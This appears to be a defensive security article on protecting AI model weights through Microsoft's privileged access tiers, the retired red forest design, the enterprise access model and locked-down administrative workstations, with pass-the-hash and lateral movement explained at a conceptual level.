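# Privileged access tiers, administrative workstations and just-in-time access for protecting AI model weights

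## What is privileged access, and why do intruders seek it?

Privileged access is the ability to change security settings, control other accounts or machines, or read an organisation's most valuable data. System administrators hold most of it because their jobs require it. Microsoft's guide *Securing privileged access* also counts other users with access to business-critical assets as privileged. At an AI company, this includes a researcher who can read the files of an unreleased model. An intruder who takes over a privileged account can do everything its owner can, so ransomware gangs and spies look for one soon after they get in. Organisations respond by limiting who holds privileged access, which machines they use it from and how long they keep it.

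### Accounts, credentials and permissions

An account is a computer system's record of a person or program that may use it. A credential is whatever proves the right to use that account, such as a password, a smart card or a cryptographic key. Each request to a system involves two checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorization determines what that account may do. A thief with a working credential passes authentication as somebody else and can then do anything that account is authorized to do. This kind of theft is hard to spot in large part because both checks are working as designed.

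To avoid asking users for a password every time they open a file or use a printer, the system issues a session token after the first login. The token is a piece of data that the user's software presents in place of the password until it expires. (Windows networks use "tickets" for this.) Someone who copies an unexpired token can often skip the login check, including any code sent to a phone.

Privilege also varies in duration. Administrators have traditionally held standing privilege, meaning that their accounts have the same high rights at all times. Under just-in-time access, an account instead receives high privilege on request and loses it automatically after a limited period. Elevation refers to both the moment the account receives the privilege and the session that follows.

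### Active Directory

In most large organisations, one system handles authentication and authorisation for nearly everything. Usually it is Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts, machines and permissions. *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes it as the most widely used product of its kind in the world. Active Directory groups accounts and machines into domains, and one or more domains into a forest. Servers called domain controllers answer a domain's login requests and hold the password data of every account in it. Members of the Domain Admins group can administer every account and machine in the domain.

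Control of Active Directory therefore brings control of all the systems and users it manages, including email and file servers. The agencies add that this control often extends to cloud services through Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity product. They also describe Active Directory as hard to defend because its default settings are permissive, it supports old protocols, and any ordinary user account can look up enough about the network to find weaknesses in it. Intruders who gather this information sometimes come to understand an organisation's Active Directory better than the organisation does.

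An AI developer that runs mostly Linux servers in a rented cloud may have a different identity system, but a small set of accounts will still control it, so the same reasoning applies.

### One intrusion, from laptop to domain controller

The Microsoft white paper *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash (PtH) Attacks and Other Credential Theft Techniques* (Jungles, Margosis et al., 2012) describes the sequence of a typical intrusion, which the example below follows.

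An employee opens an email attachment that looks like an invoice, and it runs an intruder's code on the employee's laptop. The intruder now has a foothold, a lasting presence on a machine inside the organisation. The code has only the employee's rights, but the intruder needs administrative rights on the laptop to steal other people's credentials. If the employee is an administrator of the laptop, the intruder already has those rights. Otherwise, the intruder has to exploit a software flaw to get them.

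With those rights, the intruder reads the laptop's memory. Windows keeps credentials there to support single sign-on, which lets people log in once and then open their mail and files without logging in again. The memory may hold credentials for the employee and for anyone else with a session on the machine, such as a technician who connected to fix the printer. The laptop's disk also holds a password hash for the built-in local administrator account.

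A password hash is a number that a system computes from a password with a one-way formula, so recovering the password means guessing until one fits. Systems store hashes so that a thief who copies the store does not get the passwords. But one of the Windows methods for logging in over a network accepts the hash itself as proof of identity, so an intruder can log in with a stolen hash without knowing the password. This technique is called pass-the-hash. Windows also computes these hashes without mixing in a random value, so the same password gives the same hash on every machine.

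If the IT department set up all its laptops with the same local administrator password, the hash from the first laptop also works on the others, provided that the intruder can reach them over the network and the account has the right to log in remotely. Jungles and colleagues call this step from one machine to another of about equal value "lateral movement". Ten years after the white paper, Microsoft was still warning that organisations often gave every machine the same local administrator password, and was recommending a tool that gives each machine a random one.

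The intruder goes from machine to machine, collecting credentials, and eventually reaches a server on which a domain administrator has logged in, perhaps to install backup software. The administrator's hash or ticket is in that server's memory, and the intruder uses it to connect to a domain controller as the administrator. Using credentials from one machine to reach something of higher value is called privilege escalation. The intruder then copies the password hashes of every account in the domain, which gives access to every machine the domain governs.

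Jungles and colleagues wrote that the whole sequence can take place "often in a matter of minutes", and that the logs will show little sign of trouble because each step appears as a normal login by a valid account. Removing the intruder takes far longer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that skilled intruders can stay inside Active Directory for months or years, and that evicting the most determined ones can mean resetting every user's password or rebuilding Active Directory.

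Phishing emails have become a less common way in. Google's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), an annual summary of real intrusions, attributes only 6% of initial infections in 2025 to email phishing, down from 14% the year before. Exploits of software flaws accounted for 32%, and voice phishing, in which the intruder talks someone into helping over the phone, for 11%. Many criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to a second group. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time between entry and hand-off at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. That figure describes criminals rather than intelligence services, who may prefer to go slowly, but a defence that relies on noticing the first infected laptop and disconnecting it in time looks weak against either.

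Jungles and colleagues thought Microsoft could not simply fix Windows, because the operating system has to be able to retrieve the credentials it stores, and an intruder with administrative rights can do whatever the operating system can do. If the credentials were hidden somewhere else, attackers would only need to update their tools. The paper rates even smart cards and multifactor authentication as of "minimal" effectiveness against pass-the-hash, which makes sense because the theft happens after the login. Microsoft later made credential theft harder. Jungles, Simos and colleagues (2014), in *Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2*, list new Windows features that remove plaintext passwords from memory and let administrators manage a remote machine without leaving credentials on it. But they thought the way people work matters more than any feature, and they advised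 organisations to "assume breach", that is, to plan for an intruder who is already inside.

According to the same paper, such an intruder sees the network as a graph of dependencies between accounts and computers, with a valuable target somewhere in it. The intruder wants a control path, a chain of permissions or dependencies by which control of one account or system gives control of another. In the example, the path ran from a laptop to a shared local password, then to a server, and then to the domain administrator's account. Removing any one link forces the intruder to find another route. The last link is probably the most useful to remove, because an intruder cannot steal a domain account's credentials from a machine where that account has never logged in. If the administrator had never logged in to that server, the intruder would have found nothing useful there for gaining further access.

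### Why a stolen model stays stolen

The most valuable files on an AI developer's network may well be model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on protecting frontier AI, described weights as massive matrices that mostly sit in data centres, though researchers at that time sometimes still kept copies on their laptops. Weights contain the result of everything that went into training. A report on securing weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

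Someone who copies the weights needs little else to run the model. RAND named two other requirements. The first is computing power, which it estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) for the models of the day. The second is the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which a thief might work out from the weights. In RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) contrast this with the theft of a training technique, which is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A thief who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safety training, as Thiergart noted, and the developer has no say over who uses the stolen copy or for what.

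After a break-in, an organisation can make stolen credentials worthless by resetting passwords, cancelling tokens or, at great expense, rebuilding its identity system, but none of these steps stops a copied weight file from working. The thief can duplicate the file without limit, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still in place. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing cases that involved models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

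The size of model weight files helps defenders. RAND assumed terabytes for a frontier model, and sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours, which gives defenders a chance to notice the transfer and perhaps block it. However, an intruder who controls the identity system may also control the accounts of the people who monitor the network.

*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a recent theft of both access and weights at Fireworks AI, an American startup that hosts models rather than a frontier developer. On 6 October 2026 the company discovered that someone was misusing an internal credential. It began notifying customers the next day, and at first reported no sign that anyone had reached their models or datasets. On 24 October intruders used a security incident at one of the company's cloud suppliers to break into a development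 machine. By November Fireworks had confirmed unauthorised access to some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Its repairs included replacing credentials and removing unnecessary privileges. The report links the affair to criminals who resell access to AI models and does not suggest that a state was behind it, so the case is evidence about fairly ordinary thieves.

### RAND's security levels

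How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed about thirty experts and defined five classes of attacker by the people, time and budget behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, which describes a system that should withstand such an operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions unchanged, and the table summarizes them.

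| Security level | Attacker class | Upper scale of one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
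| **SL4 (state operations begin here)** | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

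The definitions leave room for some attacks to succeed. A system at SL4 can "likely thwart most" standard state operations, and RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations of that size a year. As an illustration, if a defence stops 95% of such attempts and a state makes twenty independent attempts on the same company, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The definition of SL5 is weaker still, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and in 2024 RAND considered even that out of reach. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

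In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce just-in-time privileged access at level 3 of their scheme for protecting research insights, one level below the point where state operations begin. Because the levels are cumulative, just-in-time access is necessary in their scheme, but far from sufficient, for defence against states.

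### The four controls

Each of the controls is an attempt to break the path in the example at a different place.

- **Tiers** sort accounts and machines by how much they control, so that the credentials for Tier 0, the accounts and systems that can take control of everything else, never end up on a machine that a lesser account can take over.
- **Dedicated workstations**, or privileged access workstations, give administrators a locked-down computer without email or general web browsing, so that the invoice in the example has no way of reaching the machine on which they do privileged work.
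- **Temporary access**, or just-in-time access, leaves accounts without high privilege for most of the day, so that a thief who steals one usually gets little from it.
- **Emergency accounts**, also known as break-glass accounts, let an organisation back into its own systems when the normal route to privileged access has failed.

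## How did Microsoft's tier model and red forest work, and why was the red forest retired?

Microsoft's tier model sorts administrative accounts and the systems they manage into three levels. The red forest, officially called the Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), also moved the most powerful accounts into a separate Active Directory installation. Microsoft stopped recommending the red forest in late 2020, but it still advises organisations that run their own Active Directory to use tiers.

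Microsoft's tier model and red forest both grew out of its work on pass-the-hash. In 2012 Jungles and colleagues advised organisations to give administrators separate accounts for administrative work, and to stop powerful accounts from logging on to ordinary servers and workstations. In a 2014 version of this guidance, they turned the advice into a three-tier model and described a separate forest for administrators in an appendix.

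### The three tiers

Microsoft's *Active Directory Red Forest Design aka Enhanced Security Administrative Environment (ESAE)* has the fullest definitions of the tiers. They cover only administrative accounts, so ordinary users are outside the model.

- Tier 0 is whatever has direct or indirect administrative control of the Active Directory forest. It includes the domain controllers, the Domain Admins group and any other system that could take control of these.
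- Tier 1 is enterprise servers and applications, including cloud services. Its administrators are typically the people who maintain server operating systems.
- Tier 2 is users' workstations and other devices, which the help desk usually administers.

Most of the difficulty comes from indirect control. Jungles and colleagues point out that anyone who administers monitoring software running on the domain controllers is in effect a domain administrator. The same is true of anyone who runs the hypervisor (the software that hosts virtual machines) underneath a domain controller, and of anyone who can log in to the small management device that lets engineers control the server remotely.

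Tier 0 therefore tends to be larger than people expect. UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* lists the university's Office 365 administrators, software deployment server, backup server and remote desktop gateway in Tier 0. Microsoft treats everything in Tier 0 as equally sensitive because each part can take control of the others, so the backup server needs as much protection as a domain controller. SpecterOps' *What is Tier Zero* (2023) criticised Microsoft's definition as too high-level, and said the questions it raised either put organisations off the model or left gaps in their implementations.

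### The control rule and the logon rule

Under the control rule, an administrator's account may control systems in its own tier and, where the job requires it, in lower tiers, but never in a higher one. The rule also covers indirect control, for instance through a software agent or a service account (an account that a program uses). To control something in a lower tier, administrators must use a management tool at the higher tier that does not expose their credentials. For example, a domain administrator changes a server administrator's permissions from a console on a domain controller, without logging on to any of the servers.

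The logon rule bars an account that controls a higher tier from logging on to a lower-tier computer, because a logon can leave credentials behind. Domain administrators may not log on to ordinary servers or workstations, and server administrators may not log on to workstations.

An administrator can control a lower tier but must not leave credentials there. Jungles and colleagues adapted the tiers from two much older formal models, Bell-LaPadula and Biba. The logon rule, which protects credentials, roughly matches Bell-LaPadula, which keeps secrets from flowing to less trusted people, and the control rule roughly matches Biba, which keeps less trusted people from altering more trusted data.

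Lower-tier accounts can still use higher-tier systems. For example, a laptop must contact a domain controller when somebody logs in to the network. According to Petri's *Why You Should Use Microsoft’s Active Directory Administrative Tier Model*, help-desk staff may connect over the network to systems in any tier, even though they can manage only Tier 2. A Microsoft blog post describes server administrators logging on to a Tier 0 server to obtain temporary access, which does not break the model provided that they cannot administer that server.

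One person may need several accounts, each with its own password. A Microsoft engineer recommends at least three for anyone who administers Active Directory: one for ordinary work, one for general administration and one for Tier 0. The engineer also warns against using the company's usual identity-management software for the Tier 0 accounts, because it would either conflict with one of Active Directory's built-in protections or need Domain Admin rights.

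Windows can enforce the logon rule, so it does not depend only on administrators following it. Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* explains that an organisation can use Group Policy, which pushes settings to many machines at once, to block an account from logging on at the keyboard, over the network, through Remote Desktop, as a scheduled job or as a background service. Newer versions of Windows Server can also restrict an account to named machines.

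### How the logon rule breaks the chain

A hypothetical company has one domain controller, one database server and one laptop. Its only administrator, Dana, uses a single Domain Admins account for everything. An intruder who controls the laptop waits for Dana to log on to fix it, copies Dana's password hash from memory and uses it to connect to the domain controller.

Now suppose the company adopts tiers and Dana has an account for each. Dana fixes the laptop with the Tier 2 account, and the intruder steals its hash as before. That account has no rights on the database server, so the intruder needs another way in, such as an unpatched flaw in the database software. If that works, the intruder may find the hash of Dana's Tier 1 account in the server's memory. But the Tier 1 account cannot administer the domain controller, and Dana's Tier 0 account has never logged on to the laptop or the server,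 so its credentials are on neither machine.

Dana could still expose the Tier 0 password by typing it into the laptop in a hurry. Windows would refuse the logon, but a program that records keystrokes would already have the password. Jungles and colleagues therefore treat typing a password into a machine as giving that machine the account's powers.

The intruder has also done plenty of damage by this point. In a larger company, the Tier 2 hash might open every laptop, and the Tier 1 hash might open many of the servers and the data on them. An intruder who only wanted the database has succeeded without touching Tier 0. This is a serious limit of the tier model for an AI developer, because the servers that hold model weights would be in Tier 1 under the original definitions.

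A single server in the wrong tier can let an intruder move from a lower tier to a higher one. *When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026) describes a case from Microsoft's incident response team in which an intruder went from a help-desk workstation to control of the whole domain in under four hours, without using a previously unknown flaw. The intruder went through a privileged access management server, which stores administrators' passwords and connects administrators to the systems they manage.

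The responders often find that an organisation has put such a server in Tier 1 even though Tier 0 administrators connect through it. An intruder with a Tier 1 administrator's account can then take over the server's operating system, switch off its protections and wait for a domain administrator to start a session. The intruder may not even need to wait, because these products can change domain administrators' passwords automatically. They do this through a service account that has permission to change those passwords, and the intruder can steal that account instead. The remedy is to treat any server through which people manage Tier 0 as part of Tier 0, and to run separate connection servers for each tier.

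### The red forest

Even with careful tiering, Tier 0 accounts sit in the same Active Directory as everyone else's. A mistaken permission can give a less privileged account control of them, and anyone who copies the domain's password database gets their hashes. The red forest was an attempt to move administrators' accounts out of that database.

Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests* describes a design in which the organisation builds a second, small forest, called the red forest, that holds only the administrators' accounts, groups and workstations. Everyone else works in the original forest, called the production forest. The production forest trusts the red forest, which means only that it accepts logins by the red forest's accounts. The red forest does not trust the production forest. Administrators from the red forest can therefore log on to a production domain controller, but no production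 account, however powerful, can log on in the red forest.

With only a one-way trust, administrators could still log on throughout the production forest and leave credentials behind. Selective authentication prevents this by requiring the organisation to name the machines where red-forest accounts may log on. For the accounts that maintain Active Directory, Jungles and colleagues would typically allow only the domain controllers.

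Even an administrator's account that can change anything in production is an ordinary user account in the red forest, and changes to the red forest go through a tightly controlled offline process. So an intruder who steals one of these accounts, or an administrator who turns against the company, cannot use it to loosen the account's own restrictions or erase the red forest's audit logs.

An intruder who takes over a production domain controller through a software flaw can copy the hash of every production account, but cannot reach the red forest's password database, workstations or account settings. If a red-forest administrator logs on to the compromised domain controller, the intruder could steal that credential too, but could use it only in production. The production forest is compromised with or without a red forest. The design probably helps most before that point, by leaving fewer control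 paths to the administrators, and afterwards, by leaving the company some accounts it can still trust during the cleanup.

The red forest was easy to set up incorrectly. The Domain Admins group cannot have members from another domain, so Jungles and colleagues used the built-in Administrators group to give red-forest accounts their privileges. Yet an example in Microsoft's own training material has a red-forest account belonging to Domain Admins in production. joeware's *ESAE (aka Red Forest) is finally dead. About time* (2020), a post by a veteran Active Directory specialist, describes a Microsoft consultant giving a colleague the same unworkable instruction at a very large company.

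### Why Microsoft retired it

Microsoft withdrew its red forest recommendation in early December 2020 or shortly before. In *Retirement of Enhanced Security Admin Environment ESAE* (2020), a blog post dated 5 December, myseq reports finding the retirement notice that day. Mar-Elia, a strategist at the Active Directory security company Semperis, also dates the replacement strategy to December 2020. The joeware post preserves some of the original notice, in which Microsoft called red forest projects "often detrimental to overall security posture". They were expensive and hard to use, yet they protected only Active Directory administrators and offered only prevention.

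A second forest needs its own domain controllers, workstations, updates and staff. Jungles and colleagues had already listed cost and complexity as drawbacks in 2014. The myseq post describes a 2018 evaluation that found the design too expensive for most companies to operate. Mar-Elia thought it was a lot of overhead "for a relatively modest gain".

Many management tools also worked badly or not at all across the boundary between forests, as the 2014 paper had warned. When a tool rejects the red-forest account, the obvious workaround is to use a powerful account in the production forest, which is the kind of account the red forest was meant to eliminate.

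The red forest also left out many important administrators. Mar-Elia notes that it did not cover application administrators, who may control a company's most valuable data but have no power over Active Directory. It did not protect the administrators of cloud services either. Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment*, the current version of the retirement notice, says the design dates from when organisations ran their identity systems on their own premises. Many companies have since linked Active Directory to their cloud accounts, and intruders can use the same link.

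Mar-Elia suspected that the SolarWinds intrusion, which involved this kind of crossing, had hastened the retirement. This is doubtful because the notice was online by 5 December and the SolarWinds compromise became public on 13 December. It seems more likely that Microsoft had already decided and the intrusion then made the decision look wise. The joeware post is more cynical and argues that Microsoft had known about the problems for years but had nothing else to sell.

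Microsoft still accepts the red forest in isolated on-premises environments where cloud services may be unavailable, such as critical infrastructure and disconnected operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment). It adds that air-gapped industrial control networks often have no Active Directory of their own, so the exception does not apply to many of them. Organisations with a working red forest need not hurry to remove it, but they have to keep it updated and accept the risk of a more complicated system.

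Microsoft also runs a similar architecture for itself, citing the "extreme security requirements" of providing cloud services to the world. Microsoft's account of its internal practices describes what is probably the same arrangement, an isolated environment that administrators can enter only from secure workstations, with separate administrator identities for each service. The team behind it provides round-the-clock support to more than 40,000 administrators. A frontier AI developer could plausibly claim similar security requirements, but it would also need to pay for that sort of support.

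### The enterprise access model

The replacement is still a hierarchy, but it covers cloud services, applications and data as well as Active Directory. Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* divides an organisation's systems into three planes. The data and workload plane contains the applications and information that the organisation cares about. IT staff run those systems through the management plane, and the control plane determines who has access to what. The control rule still applies, so nobody should be able to take over a higher plane from a lower one.

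The model also distinguishes the routes into the planes. Employees, partners and customers have user access, software has application access, and administrators have privileged access, which needs the strictest protection. The old tiers map onto the new categories as follows.

| Old tier | New category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | Control plane | All access control, including cloud identity, plus network controls where these are the only or best option |
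| Tier 1 | Management plane | IT management across the whole organisation |
| Tier 1 | Data/workload plane | Management of individual applications and data, sometimes by business units |
| Tier 2 | User access | Access by partners, customers and the public as well as staff |
| Tier 2 | Application access | Access by programs through their interfaces (APIs) |

The division of Tier 1 is the most useful change for protecting assets like model weights. Microsoft divided it partly to draw attention to systems and roles that have high business value but little technical control over anything else. A researcher who can read a valuable file but cannot change security settings fits that description, and the old model had no specific category for that role.

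The boundaries between tiers are still debated. Managing workstations used to be Tier 2 work, but a modern device-management service such as Microsoft's Intune can run code on all of an organisation's machines or wipe them. Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* reports that on 18 March 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency urged organisations to harden such services, after an attack used legitimate management features rather than malware to cause widespread disruption. The article concludes that organisations should treat Intune as Tier 0. The link between on-premises and cloud identity also needs care. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, advises that accounts in the top cloud roles should exist only in the cloud, with no synchronised copy in Active Directory, so that an attacker who controls the on-premises system does not gain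 control of those accounts too.

To help organisations adopt the new strategy, Microsoft published a rapid modernization plan (RaMP). The plan prioritises stopping new risks over cleaning up old ones and sets a measure of success for each step. Its targets include a test of the emergency accounts within the past 90 days, separate administrative accounts for 100% of on-premises privileged users, and a dedicated workstation for every privileged account. Any exception that allows an old login protocol expires within a year. ADMIN Magazine points out that the plan depends on Entra ID, so it is little help to an organisation that wants to stay out of Microsoft's cloud. A newer implementation guide from Microsoft has four phases: secure the identity system, deploy hardened workstations, enforce access policies, and monitor the result.

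Mar-Elia agreed with most of the principles but found the diagram of planes confusing, and Microsoft's staff do not describe the planes consistently. UgurTGudekli equates the data plane with Tier 2, while the official documentation derives it from Tier 1.

### Is tiering still sound?

Microsoft's documents are inconsistent about whether organisations should still use the tier model. The enterprise access model "supersedes and replaces" it, and the page on tiers now limits them to isolated Active Directory environments that use a particular Microsoft product for temporary privilege. But the retirement notice recommends a tiered approach to organisations that cannot move to the cloud, and UgurTGudekli answers "Absolutely" to the question of whether a company with a password vault still needs tiers. Quest, which sells Active Directory software, considers it a mistake to think the new model replaces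 the old one.

The main objection to tiering is that people do not keep it up. Mar-Elia says that many organisations never adopted tiers, or adopted them only in part, because of the cost and complexity. Jungles and colleagues had warned that administrators will look for easier ways to do their jobs if a system is hard to use. The categories can also fit badly. Microsoft says that it divided Tier 1 partly to suit developers who run their own systems, because the old model focused too much on traditional infrastructure roles. This second objection probably applies to most AI companies.

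However, a commenter on the joeware post with 20 years' experience of large directories reports using tiers everywhere, together with just-in-time access, and says they work well when people understand them. Tiering can also start small. A Microsoft guide shows how to isolate domain administrators and domain controllers with as few as two group policies, although full tiering takes more. Mar-Elia himself would put tiers and dedicated workstations in place first and add the newer cloud controls later because, he argues, companies that balked at tiers are unlikely to manage something more complicated.

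These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements, and several of the practitioners work for vendors. Still, the move to the cloud did not end the kind of credential theft that the logon rule guards against. The complaints about rigidity are strongest for Tiers 1 and 2, where many people have overlapping jobs, and weaker for Tier 0, which should contain few accounts and machines. A reasonable compromise is to enforce the rules strictly in Tier 0 and allow more flexibility in the other tiers. Somebody still has to check every new backup tool, monitoring agent and management server for control over Tier 0, because any of them can create a control path that the original plan did not include.

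## Why do administrators need a separate workstation?

Administrators need a separate workstation because whoever controls the computer an administrator types on can do anything that administrator can do. Tiers do not solve this problem on their own. In the earlier example, Dana never used the Tier 0 account on the laptop or the database server, but Dana has to use that account from some computer. If Dana also opens attachments from strangers on that computer, an intruder can use one to take it over and wait for Dana to log in to the Tier 0 account.

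The argument for a locked-down privileged access workstation rests on the clean source principle, which also explains why several cheaper arrangements fail.

### The clean source principle

The clean source principle requires everything that a system's security depends on to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* counts anything that can control a system as one of these dependencies, so if A can control B, A must be at least as trustworthy as B.

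The relation is transitive. If B can also control C, then T(B) ≥ T(C), so T(A) ≥ T(C) even if A has no permissions over C and the people who run A have never heard of C.

An intruder needs to compromise only one dependency to gain control. Suppose ten things can control a domain controller, and each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Reducing the number of dependencies can therefore help as much as strengthening them.

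The trade site Petri applies the clean source principle to a domain controller, whose dependencies include the domain administrators' accounts and workstations. According to SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025), modern enterprises violate the principle constantly. Microsoft attributes this to decades of growth that left them with many thousands of control relationships, some of them circular.

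### What an administrator's computer depends on

When Dana types a command to a domain controller, the controller's security depends first on the keyboard. A tampered keyboard can record the Tier 0 password or send its own commands. For this reason, Microsoft's consultants sometimes speak of a "clean keyboard", by which they mean the whole machine Dana is using.

The operating system receives every keystroke and draws everything on the screen. One of Microsoft's old security "laws" is that a computer stops being yours once an attacker can alter its operating system. Malware that controls the operating system can show Dana one command and send another.

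Most companies also run a device management service such as Intune, and anyone who controls the service can remotely install a keystroke recorder on Dana's machine.

Installation media matter because an altered copy of the operating system is compromised from the start, and the attacker may control the results of any security scan that runs on it. The hardware supplier comes even earlier because it provides the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine before the operating system loads.

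Nobody can check all of this completely, so an organisation has to decide how much to check. Microsoft starts with a new device that the manufacturer has built to the customer's security specifications. It considers a rigorous review of every component and installation disk appropriate for organisations that face highly sophisticated attackers, but ranks this below its other recommendations. A frontier AI developer does face such attackers, but the ranking still seems right, because inspecting a laptop's chips adds little protection if people also use the laptop for everyday work such as opening invoices.

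Microsoft allows one exception to the principle. Staff and partners may use personal devices for ordinary work, because the assets involved are worth relatively little. The exception does not cover privileged work.

### Why multi-factor login does not save the session

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a hardware key, as well as a password. It protects well against someone who has stolen only the password, but much less against someone who already controls the computer.

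Suppose malware controls Dana's laptop. When Dana logs in with a password and hardware key, the server sends the laptop a session token. The malware can copy the token or send its own commands through the open session. To the server, those commands look like Dana's, sent from Dana's laptop after a valid login. Some systems tie the token to a chip in the laptop so that a copy won't work elsewhere, but malware on the laptop can still use the original.

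*Security architecture anti-patterns*, a 2019 paper on six common design mistakes, compares this to the hijacking of online banking sessions. The paper comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

A Microsoft slide deck lists twelve common ways to defeat multi-factor login, including intercepting sessions and calling the help desk about a dead laptop. It describes all twelve as trivial for an attacker who controls the computer. That is an exaggeration, because the list includes fake fingerprints and electron microscopes, but an intruder on Dana's laptop would not need such difficult methods.

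The second factor is still worth having. *Privileged User Access* (2026), a security standard from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), requires a phishing-resistant one on a separate device. Malware on the laptop then cannot log in until Dana does. This delays the intruder and may give defenders a chance to notice, but once Dana logs in, the intruder can use the session.

The same reasoning applies to products that store administrators' passwords or grant them temporary privilege. Microsoft, citing its investigations of real incidents, rejects some vendors' claim that such products make up for an insecure device. Microsoft has its own products to sell, but the NCSC, which does not, reached much the same conclusion about jump servers.

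### Three designs compared

Using two computers is inconvenient, so organisations look for ways to use just one. Three designs are common, but only one satisfies the clean source principle.

A jump server, or bastion host, is a hardened server through which administrators connect to the systems they manage. Suppose Dana, an administrator, reads email on an ordinary laptop and uses the same laptop to open a remote desktop window to the jump server. Even if the jump server is secure, everything Dana types and sees passes through the laptop, so an intruder there can wait for Dana to connect and then use the session. The design fails because the laptop controls the session but deserves less trust than the systems at the other end.

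The NCSC calls this mistake "browse-up" administration, and considers it a misconception that a jump server can make a connection from an untrusted device trustworthy. It counts any device used to browse the web or read external email as untrusted. Outside contractors raise the same problem. If a supplier's engineer connects remotely to fix a server, the server's security depends partly on the supplier's laptop.

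Jump servers still give defenders one place to record what administrators do, and they reduce the number of services a network exposes to the outside. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use them with dedicated workstations, which is consistent with the principle because the connection then starts from a trusted machine.

**An administrative virtual machine on an ordinary laptop.** A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one, called the host. Dana uses the ordinary laptop for email and runs a hardened virtual machine on it for privileged work. The host passes every keystroke to the virtual machine, holds its memory and displays its screen. An intruder with administrative rights on the host can read or change all of these, even if the virtual machine is well configured. This design also fails because the less trusted system controls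 the more trusted one.

**An ordinary virtual machine on a hardened laptop.** Dana's laptop is locked down, and email and web browsing happen inside a virtual machine. The fake invoice infects only the virtual machine, so the intruder can read Dana's mail but has no control over the host or the privileged session. Control runs from the more trusted system to the less trusted one, as the principle requires.

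The last two designs use the same parts and differ only in which system runs inside the other. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* accepts an everyday virtual machine on a hardened host and warns against the reverse. The NCSC calls the accepted design "browse-down". It also accepts a version in which the administrator does the risky browsing on a separate machine, through a remote desktop window on the hardened laptop.

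The third design is only as secure as the isolation between the virtual machine and the host. An intruder could cross that boundary by exploiting a flaw in the virtualisation software or a convenience such as a shared clipboard or folder. Such software flaws are valuable and fairly rare, but an intelligence service can afford them. For the few people who administer Tier 0 at an AI developer, two physical computers are probably worth the trouble.

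Microsoft's advice is not always strict. Its *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests that organisations deterred by the price of physical machines could host the workstations in a dedicated virtual desktop service with heavily controlled access. If administrators connect to that service from ordinary laptops, it is effectively a jump server.

### How to build a privileged access workstation

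Microsoft announced its first public guidance on these machines in *Secure High Privilege Credentials with Privileged Access Workstations*. The guidance drew on its experience with workstations for running its own cloud services. Microsoft's later guidance places the workstation at the top of three levels of device. The table gives the main differences between the levels, taken from *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story*.

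| | Enterprise | Specialized | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and general browsing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Websites | Most allowed | Most allowed | Only an approved list |
| Users can install their own software | Yes | No | No |
| Enrolment of personal devices | Allowed | Refused | Refused |

The privileged workstation runs only programs on an approved list, and its users have no administrative rights on it. The device management service installs new programs. An attachment that reached the machine would usually fail to run because it wouldn't be on the list.

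Blocking email and web browsing on an administrative workstation removes the most common routes for phishing. Administrators still need a browser, because they manage cloud services through websites. Microsoft therefore distinguishes between general browsing and visits to a few known administrative sites.

**Network destinations.** The older *Configure* guide tells organisations to block the workstation from the internet altogether. The later guidance allows only destinations on an approved list, presumably because a machine with no internet access cannot administer a cloud. The servers should also refuse remote administration from any computer that is not a privileged access workstation. Otherwise, Dana or an intruder could still administer them from the ordinary laptop.

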